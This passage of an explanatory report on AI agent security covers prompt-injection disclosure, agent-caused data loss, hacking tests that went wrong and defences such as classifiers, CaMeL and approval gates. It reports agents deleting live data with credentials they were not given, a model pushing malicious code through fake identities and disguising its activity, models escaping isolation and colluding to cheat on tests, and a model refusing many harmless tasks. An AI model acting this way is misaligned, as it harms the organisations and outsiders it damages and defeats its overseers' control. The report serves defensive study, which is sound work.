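A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after the vendor fixes it. Salesforce took six weeks to fix ForcedLeak, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Customers are at risk without knowing it until the fix, but publishing earlier would give criminals instructions for an attack.

Not every report leads to a fix or an official record. Cursor responded to Zenity's report with advice for its users. In November 2025, Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in its coding tool Antigravity. Google said it was working on the problem, but new reports of it did not qualify for a bounty (a reward for finding flaws). The number of official vulnerability records therefore depends partly on what each vendor considers a vulnerability.

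A vendor that runs a product on its own servers can also fix a flaw without telling anyone. Microsoft published a record for EchoLeak even though its customers had nothing to install, but other companies are less open. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes a series of flaws that Rein Security found in the assistant of "a major retailer". The retailer is not named, so shoppers cannot tell whether the flaws put their data at risk.

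### Gaps and biases in the record

Bounties influence where researchers look for security flaws. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti earned more than $50,000 by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. In one attack, he used a feature that emails customers a copy of their chat to send phishing messages from a company's own address. A company that builds its own invoice agent usually offers no bounty for flaws in it, and outsiders may have no way to test it. The lack of published flaws in such agents is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

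Most of the researchers who found these flaws also work for companies that sell security products. Aim Labs' page on EchoLeak promotes its own protective software and describes a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity", although the attack copied data and did not need to alter any. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw, but buyers should check what the researchers actually did rather than rely on the headline.

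Incident databases can list a researcher's demonstration as an attack. The OECD entry on Capsule Security's findings, part of which is AI-generated, describes the flaws as "exploited in practice", but its summary mentions only that researchers discovered them. Counting such entries as thefts would overstate how often criminals succeed.

Other thefts may go unrecorded. A successful prompt injection may leave only an ordinary-looking email and an answer with a broken image, whereas a malicious package leaves a file in a public repository, where security companies can scan for it. This could be one reason the documented criminal cases involve malicious code, though criminals may also prefer a method they already know works. That preference may be changing, since Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing prompt-injection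 tools to use against agents.

Security companies can count attempted attacks, though they cannot see every success. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point showing that its detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all prompts it observed. If 1% of outside documents contained attacks and 0.21% of those attacks succeeded, an agent reading 5,000 such documents a day would suffer about 38 successful attacks a year, roughly 100 times as many as if one document in 10,000 contained an attack. Check Point's detections probably include crude attempts, researchers' tests and false alarms, so the rate of serious attacks should be well below 1%, but the published cases cannot show how far below.

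## Reported damage by agents with no attacker involved

Agents have also destroyed data and caused outages while trying to finish ordinary work, with no attacker involved. These cases usually become public when an angry user posts about them, often before anyone has established the cause.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the hosting company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

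The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for testing changes. It came across a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The volume held live customer data, and a single request deleted it in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

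Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far customers can restrict a Railway token. Crane says they cannot limit it by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace or one project, and says customers can limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS had an account-wide token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live database. But none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of action, so Crane seems to be right that PocketOS could not have created a token only for managing domains.

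Accounts also differ on how the agent got its access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS allowed the agent production-level access, but Crane says nobody gave it that access and it found the token by searching. This makes little difference to security, because an agent that can read a file can use any password in it. It matters more for judging the model, since searching for a credential is worse than misusing one the user provided.

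Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. Its API, the interface that programs use, deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, according to Crane. PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old copy and rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab explains that the request had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered the data, which Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The 48-hour delay now also applies to the API.

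The model made the first mistake by deleting the volume without checking its contents, when nobody had asked it to delete anything. The request would have failed if the token had had narrower permissions. If the deletion had taken effect after a delay, PocketOS could have undone it, and with a recent backup stored elsewhere, the company could have restored the bookings that day. Any of these measures would have greatly reduced the damage, though none would have improved the model's judgement.

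When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a mistake even if that explanation is wrong. The agent also quoted a rule, apparently from its instructions, that forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A sensible reader would apply that rule to databases too, but the agent did not.

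### Deleted files and a cloud outage

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, leaving only press reports as sources, such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files instead of about 7,300. It also destroyed the project's Git history. The developer could still see thousands of file names but could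 not restore the contents.

The agent had written the cleanup script itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. Failing to recognise a junction is an ordinary programming error that a human could also make. This agent misjudged the location of files it was supposed to delete, whereas the agent at PocketOS chose to delete something nobody had mentioned.

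Asking for confirmation might not have helped, because the developer would have seen a request to clean up a test folder and probably agreed. Giving the agent read-only access to the live files would have worked better, because it only needed to copy them but could also delete them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup, which would have let the developer recover most of the work.

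OpenAI's Codex has made a similar mistake. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The model tried to define a temporary folder using the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then accidentally deleted the real home folder. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox and automatic review. A contributor to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reports that a Mac lost the contents of its Documents folder in September with full access off. The post does not establish that Codex deleted the files, but if it did, the case would be more worrying because the sandbox should have prevented it.

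Agents have reportedly caused damage at large companies with experienced engineers too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a press report linking Amazon's own coding agents to at least two disruptions at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. In one, an agent troubleshooting a fault decided to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment, and Amazon's cost-analysis systems were down for about 13 hours.

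Engineers often repair cloud systems by deleting a component and rebuilding it, so the agent's decision might have been reasonable in a test environment, but in a live one it needed a check first. Halamish and Tokarev do not say whose permissions the agent was using or whether a person approved the step, so it is hard to divide the blame between the model and Amazon's controls.

### Cyera's collection of cases

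Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, report 188 cases in which autonomous AI systems harmed an organisation directly with no outside attacker involved. These are among 344 verified cases that mattered to businesses. To find them, Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and sort the records, and Cyera's researchers reviewed the results by hand.

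| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Broken access rules or bypassed safeguards | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silently corrupted or invented data | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not mention any overlap. The definition of the 188 cases also changes. Elsewhere in the article, they are cases that involved companies' production environments. In *I Asked an AI Agent to Help*, a post by MrsBotatoPotato, who worked on the project, they are the cases out of 344 that "hit production". An agent that wipes a developer's own laptop would count under one definition but perhaps not the other.

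Some cases in the collection have little to do with AI agents as businesses use them. Some involve robotaxis that freeze and strand their passengers. In another, a publicly accessible database exposed 3.7 million customer records from an AI chatbot at Sears, and would have done so whether or not the chatbot could take any action.

Several examples each rest on one user's GitHub report, and such reports can be wrong about the cause. One developer who blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes later traced the fault to a tool of their own. In three of Cyera's cases, agents stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000, which could be a coincidence or one story that changed as people retold it. The article also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane had announced a month before the article came out that Railway had recovered the data.

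Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. Its website advertises Agent Guardian, and the article recommends two kinds of data protection for agents, both of which Cyera sells. This does not make the cases false, and Halamish and Tokarev are probably right that companies keep many incidents to themselves. There may therefore be fewer than 188 confirmed cases but far more incidents in total.

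The collection is more useful for showing which kinds of accident recur. Deletion is the largest category, and coding agents caused nearly all of it. That may be because these agents have wide access to files and often act without asking for confirmation. It may also be because programmers started using agents early and tend to report faults publicly.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

Developers and government institutes give models a simulated network to attack to test whether they can hack. In the summer of 2026, several of these tests led to attacks on real people and companies. The testers had asked for an attack and turned off safeguards, so these cases are not comparable with an agent that deletes a database while fixing a credential.

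The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of AI agents in July, using seven models. Each agent had to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and disabled the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same test.

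In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by using fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no harm, but warned that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being alert. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

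Mistakes in the test contributed to the attacks. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

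Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September. In all four, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
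- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. It did this in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SC Media UK reported that 1,200 OpenAI agents had earlier colluded to cheat on evaluations. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what a group of models was doing instead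 of answering the test questions, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*. The same database lists a similar incident with a Meta model in August.

### Whether the model or the settings were at fault

The testers arguably created the problem. They told capable models to hack, removed the models' filters and, sometimes by accident, connected the models to the internet. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

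AISI emphasises that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work get it without the filters that come with Fable 5. Filters against hacking probably would not have helped PocketOS, because a deletion with a valid token looks like routine administration.

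The other explanation is that the models themselves were at fault, and differences between models in AISI's test support it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 50 tests. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Anthropic also found a difference in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

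Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. If it sincerely believed this, its attacks were closer to accidents than to disregard for other people. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

Anthropic changed its view after further experiments, in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and regrets relying on what Claude said it believed. The same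 caution applies to Crane's confession.

The company sells the model and had good reason to prefer the first explanation, so its change of mind carries some weight. AISI independently reached a similar conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of AISI's own incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly.

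Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model that stopped of its own accord may have done so by chance, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

The lower rates in newer models are hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from models recognising that they are being tested. In Anthropic's repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. This doesn't show what they would do in a real system that they mistook for a simulation.

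Overall, the evidence suggests that the models themselves were at fault and that permissive settings let their attacks reach outsiders. The settings explain why the attacks got as far as they did, but not why one model attacked so much more often than others in the same test. OpenAI's incident is the hardest to attribute to permissive settings, because its models broke through the isolation meant to contain them.

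The most relevant similarity for a business is how the agents dealt with obstacles. The PocketOS agent got stuck, found a token it hadn't been given, and assumed without checking that the deletion would affect only staging. Opus 4.7 assumed without checking that a real company was part of its exercise. An agent that persists when it should stop and ask could damage a company without any hacking, though two cases don't establish a pattern, and the laboratory evidence on unsafe tool calls mostly involves users who ask for something harmful.

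### Why nobody can calculate an incident rate

Like the surveys of suspected incidents, public reports give a number of incidents but not the total number of tasks agents performed, because people don't post on Reddit about routine tasks that agents complete correctly.

Cyera found 65 deletions. Suppose that over the same period people ran 100 million sessions in which an agent could delete something important. If Cyera found every deletion, the rate would be about one in 1.5 million sessions. If it found only one in 100, the rate would be about one in 15,000. The true rate could easily lie outside that range, because both the number of sessions and the share of deletions that people report are unknown.

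Counting the successes mentioned in an incident report doesn't give a reliable failure rate either. The developer who lost 48,218 files had ten successful jobs before the failed one, but an estimate of one failure in eleven would be far too high, since the public heard about these jobs only because the last one failed.

Test incidents are easier to count because testers keep records of every run. The share of Mythos 5 runs in the table comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other figures come from AISI's report and Anthropic's September assessment.

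| Runs in the count | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Anthropic, hacking tests that might have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, everything in its wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The results range from one in five to one in 69 million, mainly because the denominators include different kinds of runs. Most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests, and many of the agents in them probably had no way to reach an outside system, so including them makes the behaviour look rare. A fairer denominator would include only runs with open internet access and a similar task, and would probably be much smaller than 141,000. AISI's 21% is calculated this way, but it covers only one model on two difficult challenges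 with the filters off.

Counting uneventful runs also requires checking that nothing went wrong in them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. AISI has rechecked about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. Most businesses could not do the same, because they do not keep complete records of what their agents did.

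Model developers have more data, but it does not show how often agents cause damage by mistake either. Anthropic studied its customers' tool calls and identified those that appeared irreversible, but could not determine which of them were mistakes. A business that records every task it gives an agent, and notes which ones went wrong, is better placed to find out.

Without such records, a rise in reports is hard to interpret. Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep increase from December, which Halamish and Tokarev link to the spread of coding agents. If ten times as many agents produced ten times as many reports, the risk of using any one of them would not have changed. It could even have fallen if users had also become more likely to report problems.

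## Tests of protective measures

A company that cannot calculate how often its agents fail can still test a protective measure by running the same tasks and attacks with and without it. The test should measure both how many attacks succeed and how much legitimate work the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless. Kim and colleagues counted 60 defence methods in the literature up to October 2025.

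### Training models to rank instructions

Some developers train their models on an instruction hierarchy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the hierarchy defines what the model should do when the company's standing instructions conflict with those of a user or a third party. Anthropic also plants instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they look urgent or official. Customers get this protection without configuring anything.

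*The Attacker Moves Second* gives reason to doubt that published defences work as well as reported. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat it. In one method, a language model rewrites a planted instruction over many rounds, building on the versions that score best against the defended agent. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

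Meta-SecAlign, Meta's specially trained model, followed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Measures that only change the prompt did no better. "Spotlighting" marks part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, and "sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these measures as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One attack beat sandwiching by presenting the attacker's steps as a prerequisite for the user's own task, so repeating that task did not help.

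The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend to break it. Their results therefore do not contradict the falling attack success rates that developers report for newer models.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. They suspect the model recognised a security test, in which case it might refuse less often in real use. The 52 refusals probably span several setups, since the model completed 69% of the tasks in the simplest one.

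### Classifiers that screen inputs

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and flags or removes anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic uses classifiers in Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, and has tested them against an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards therefore stopped about five in six of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

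The attacker combined techniques already known to work, so the figures are weaker evidence about new techniques. Anthropic does not report how often the classifiers interfere with harmless pages. It describes a 1% attack success rate as still a meaningful risk.

Classifiers that anyone can download have done worse. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that learns only whether an attack succeeded and rewrites its instruction up to six times. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model. DRIFT and Progent, which are not classifiers, restrict an agent's tool calls to those the user's request seems to need.

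| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| DataFilter | Model that removes instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | No figure |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18 points |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls | No figure | 7.7% | 7 points at most |

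In the test with the fixed attack, PIGuard blocked every attempt, but it also removed material that the agent needed for its work. It fails more often against a stronger attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could also see its confidence score.

Vague requests make screening harder. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify every detail, such as a new address to record, with requests that let outside text determine the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list is at a web address. Attacks got past the screening tool PIGuard in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, an item added by an attacker can look like any other. A company can reduce this risk by giving its agents more precise tasks, although this makes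 them somewhat less convenient to use.

Progent and DRIFT did better on open-ended requests, where attacks succeeded 11% of the time or less. On many of these tasks they let the agent use only tools that read information, which stops the attacker but may also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

### Least privilege, credentials and isolation

Progent's results are a direct test of least privilege. A company also has to decide how an agent proves that it has permission. OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task and exchanging it for a short-lived credential that works only for one system and one kind of action. A separate service should hold any long-lived passwords outside the model's context window, so that the model cannot leak them.

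At PocketOS, an expired token would have protected the live database, just as a token with narrower permissions would have. But an agent can still do a great deal before its token expires. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid, so security staff need to be able to stop the agent and revoke its access separately.

Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic restrict the damage if an agent or its tools go wrong. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a coding agent fixing a bug reads a planted instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may try, but the repository's rules block both changes, and network limits stop it from sending the code elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower measure that lets an agent automatically open only web addresses that are already publicly indexed. This should block addresses an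 attacker has made up to carry stolen data.

Most evidence for these measures comes from incidents rather than controlled tests. In the hacking tests that went wrong, models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached real outside systems, so a company should try to break out of its own sandbox before relying on it.

The Forum describes a proposal to ban any agent from combining all three elements of the lethal trifecta. An invoice agent that reads outsiders' emails and the company's supplier records would then be unable to contact anyone outside the company. It could not leak the records, but employees would have to answer suppliers' questions themselves. The Forum acknowledges that such restrictions may make agents less useful but does not estimate by how much. The ban suits a company that cannot measure its agent's failure rate, because the ban does not depend on that measurement.

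### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use outside data while preventing that data from determining which actions the agent takes. For example, if a clerk asks an agent to summarise a supplier's latest invoice and email the summary to the finance director, text in the invoice cannot make the agent take a different action.

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, has it summarised and sends the summary to the director.
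2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT (2026)* explains. The director's address came from the clerk, while the summary came from an outsider.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules and either allows or blocks the call.

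If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the supplier list to a stranger, the program does not forward it, because it has no such step. The attacker can still influence the values that the program uses, so the summary might be false. If the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice, the program may take the account number from the invoice. A rule against paying accounts that come from outsiders would block forged numbers, but also genuine ones unless the program looks them up in the company's own records.

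None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* worked this way. Five of the researchers who defeated them had helped design CaMeL, so they had some interest in showing that other approaches fail. But Ma and colleagues, who did not design CaMeL, found it the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* describes CaMeL as completing about as many tasks as other agents. Later tests with AgentDojo's tasks found a much larger drop in the number of tasks completed.

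| Test | Compared with | Tasks completed in the comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys (2026)* | No defence | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| *SecureClaw (2026)* | SecureClaw's own defence | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL without its data rules | 66.7% | 37.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the first two tests. All three papers present a competing design, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL well. CaMeL needs some tuning because the planning model has to write a program for data it has not seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format.

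Garby and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.2 on banking tasks, CaMeL stopped 239 of 240 attacks even with its data rules switched off. Switching them on stopped every attack but cut completed tasks from 32 of 48 to 18. Planning in advance is generally enough for two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, because the attack needs a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never include. The data rules matter more against an attacker who targets the values in the plan, as a sender of forged invoices would. AgentDojo's fixed attacks may understate the benefit of these rules.

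Planning also fails if the user asks the agent to follow instructions it has not yet read. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which let the attacker control the agent again.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues used it without data rules in a system where one agent delegates work to four specialists. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That is still a large loss for a business, and data rules could add to it. CaMeL can also increase running costs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version for agents that operate a computer used 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended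 agent. A fake cookie banner could still mislead that version.

### Attempts to improve CaMeL

RANDORI, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, tests its program on a simulated bank until it runs without errors, and only then runs it on real accounts. Its planning model can also approve a particular use of outside data in advance, such as taking the amount due from a bill. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate. There were only 16 different tasks, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

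Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can show that a bill is fraudulent if the user has told the agent to trust it. Without advance approvals, RANDORI blocked this attack too, but the share of tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

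Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL relabels a variable only when the program changes it, so a program can reveal whether a secret balance is above some threshold by leaving a variable unchanged. The researchers' own interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak, but the proofs depend on the company labelling its data sources correctly.

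CaMeL can fail when companies use several agents together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave it to each of three agents and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The first two agents safely treated an instruction planted in the applicant database as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

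The researchers' fix passes instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the fix. In the system of specialists, the fix lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The attacks were predetermined, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so a test with adaptive attacks would be more informative.

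### Checking actions against trusted records

CaMeL controls where data can go. A simpler measure is to check each consequential action against a record that outsiders cannot change. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on agents that maintain computer networks. An agent receives a task and a document, such as a log or a support ticket, and chooses one of six simulated tools. The most dangerous tool changes a network's configuration.

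In 80 scenarios, the document contains an attack, such as a false claim that a manager has approved a change. In another ten, the company has actually approved a change. Three small open models were tested on every scenario.

| Protection | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions | 25.6% | 100% |
| Instructions with a repeated reminder | 21.7% | Not tested |
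| Marking the document as untrusted | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model pass | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Rule-based gate | 0% | 100% |

In the second pass, the same model judged the proposed action without seeing the document, so the attacker's text could not mislead it directly. Unsafe actions fell to 10%, ranging from 0% with Llama 3.1 8B to 29% with Qwen2.5-7B. The model also did not see the company's approval records, so it could not tell a genuine approval from a false one. Shayoni and colleagues did not test this check on the approved changes, so it is unknown how many of those it would have blocked.

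The gate is ordinary software that allows a configuration change only if the official record shows an active approval for that tool, device and change, within the scheduled maintenance period. Otherwise it substitutes a harmless step, such as reading the logs. When Shayoni and colleagues altered the records so that one or more details did not match, the gate blocked all 90 altered cases and allowed all ten valid ones.

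The zero in the table follows largely from the design, because the researchers assumed that an attacker could not alter the records, and the gate never relied on the document. More usefully, the gate blocked no approved changes, whereas the total ban blocked all of them. The ban also missed 12 attacks, all of which persuaded agents to look up the layout of the internal network, so a company that protects only its most dangerous tool can still lose sensitive information.

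A real gate would be harder to build, because agents take many steps and companies' records contain errors. The approach is still consistent with other results, including those for the check before sending in the simulated asset manager and the blocked calls in the GAP benchmark.

### Approval by people

A company can ask a person to review an agent's action when no record can show whether it is right. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a reviewer can catch a bad action whether it comes from poor reasoning, a misunderstood request or an attack, which few other measures can do.

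However, reviewers need more than the name of a familiar tool. OpenAI advises showing them the proposed effect, the system it would change and the destination of any data. Those details could have saved the developer's 48,218 files only if the software had worked out where the folders led.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer sees a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving roughly a thousand others. If software could safely approve 95 of the daily requests, one in 50 of the remaining requests would be harmful, and the reviewer would have more time for each.

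The Forum warns that people who approve requests without checking them can create an illusion of oversight, and it lists the effect of fatigue as an open research question. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions, but fatigue is not the only possible explanation. A company could measure the problem by inserting harmless test requests that a reviewer should reject and counting how many are approved.

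### Approval by another model

A company can also have a second model approve actions. OpenAI describes "guardian agents" that quickly evaluate an agent's requests for access. It also distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model's assessment that a payment looks wrong. OpenAI says an advisory check should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

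Little public evidence exists on how well automated approval works in coding agents. The reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files mostly involved users who had turned off both the sandbox and automatic review. Automatic review may have helped prevent deletions for other users, but the sandbox alone might explain the difference. OpenAI also did not say how many sessions ran with each setting.

The second model pass in *NetInjectBench* is the closest controlled test, though it used small models and no coding tasks. It also points to a difficulty with the method, since a reviewing model that reads everything the agent has read can be misled by the same planted text, while one that sees only the proposed action may lack the context to judge it. A useful trial would give people and a reviewing model the same sample of coding agents' actions, then compare how many harmful actions each approved and how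 many harmless ones each blocked.

### Protection against mistakes

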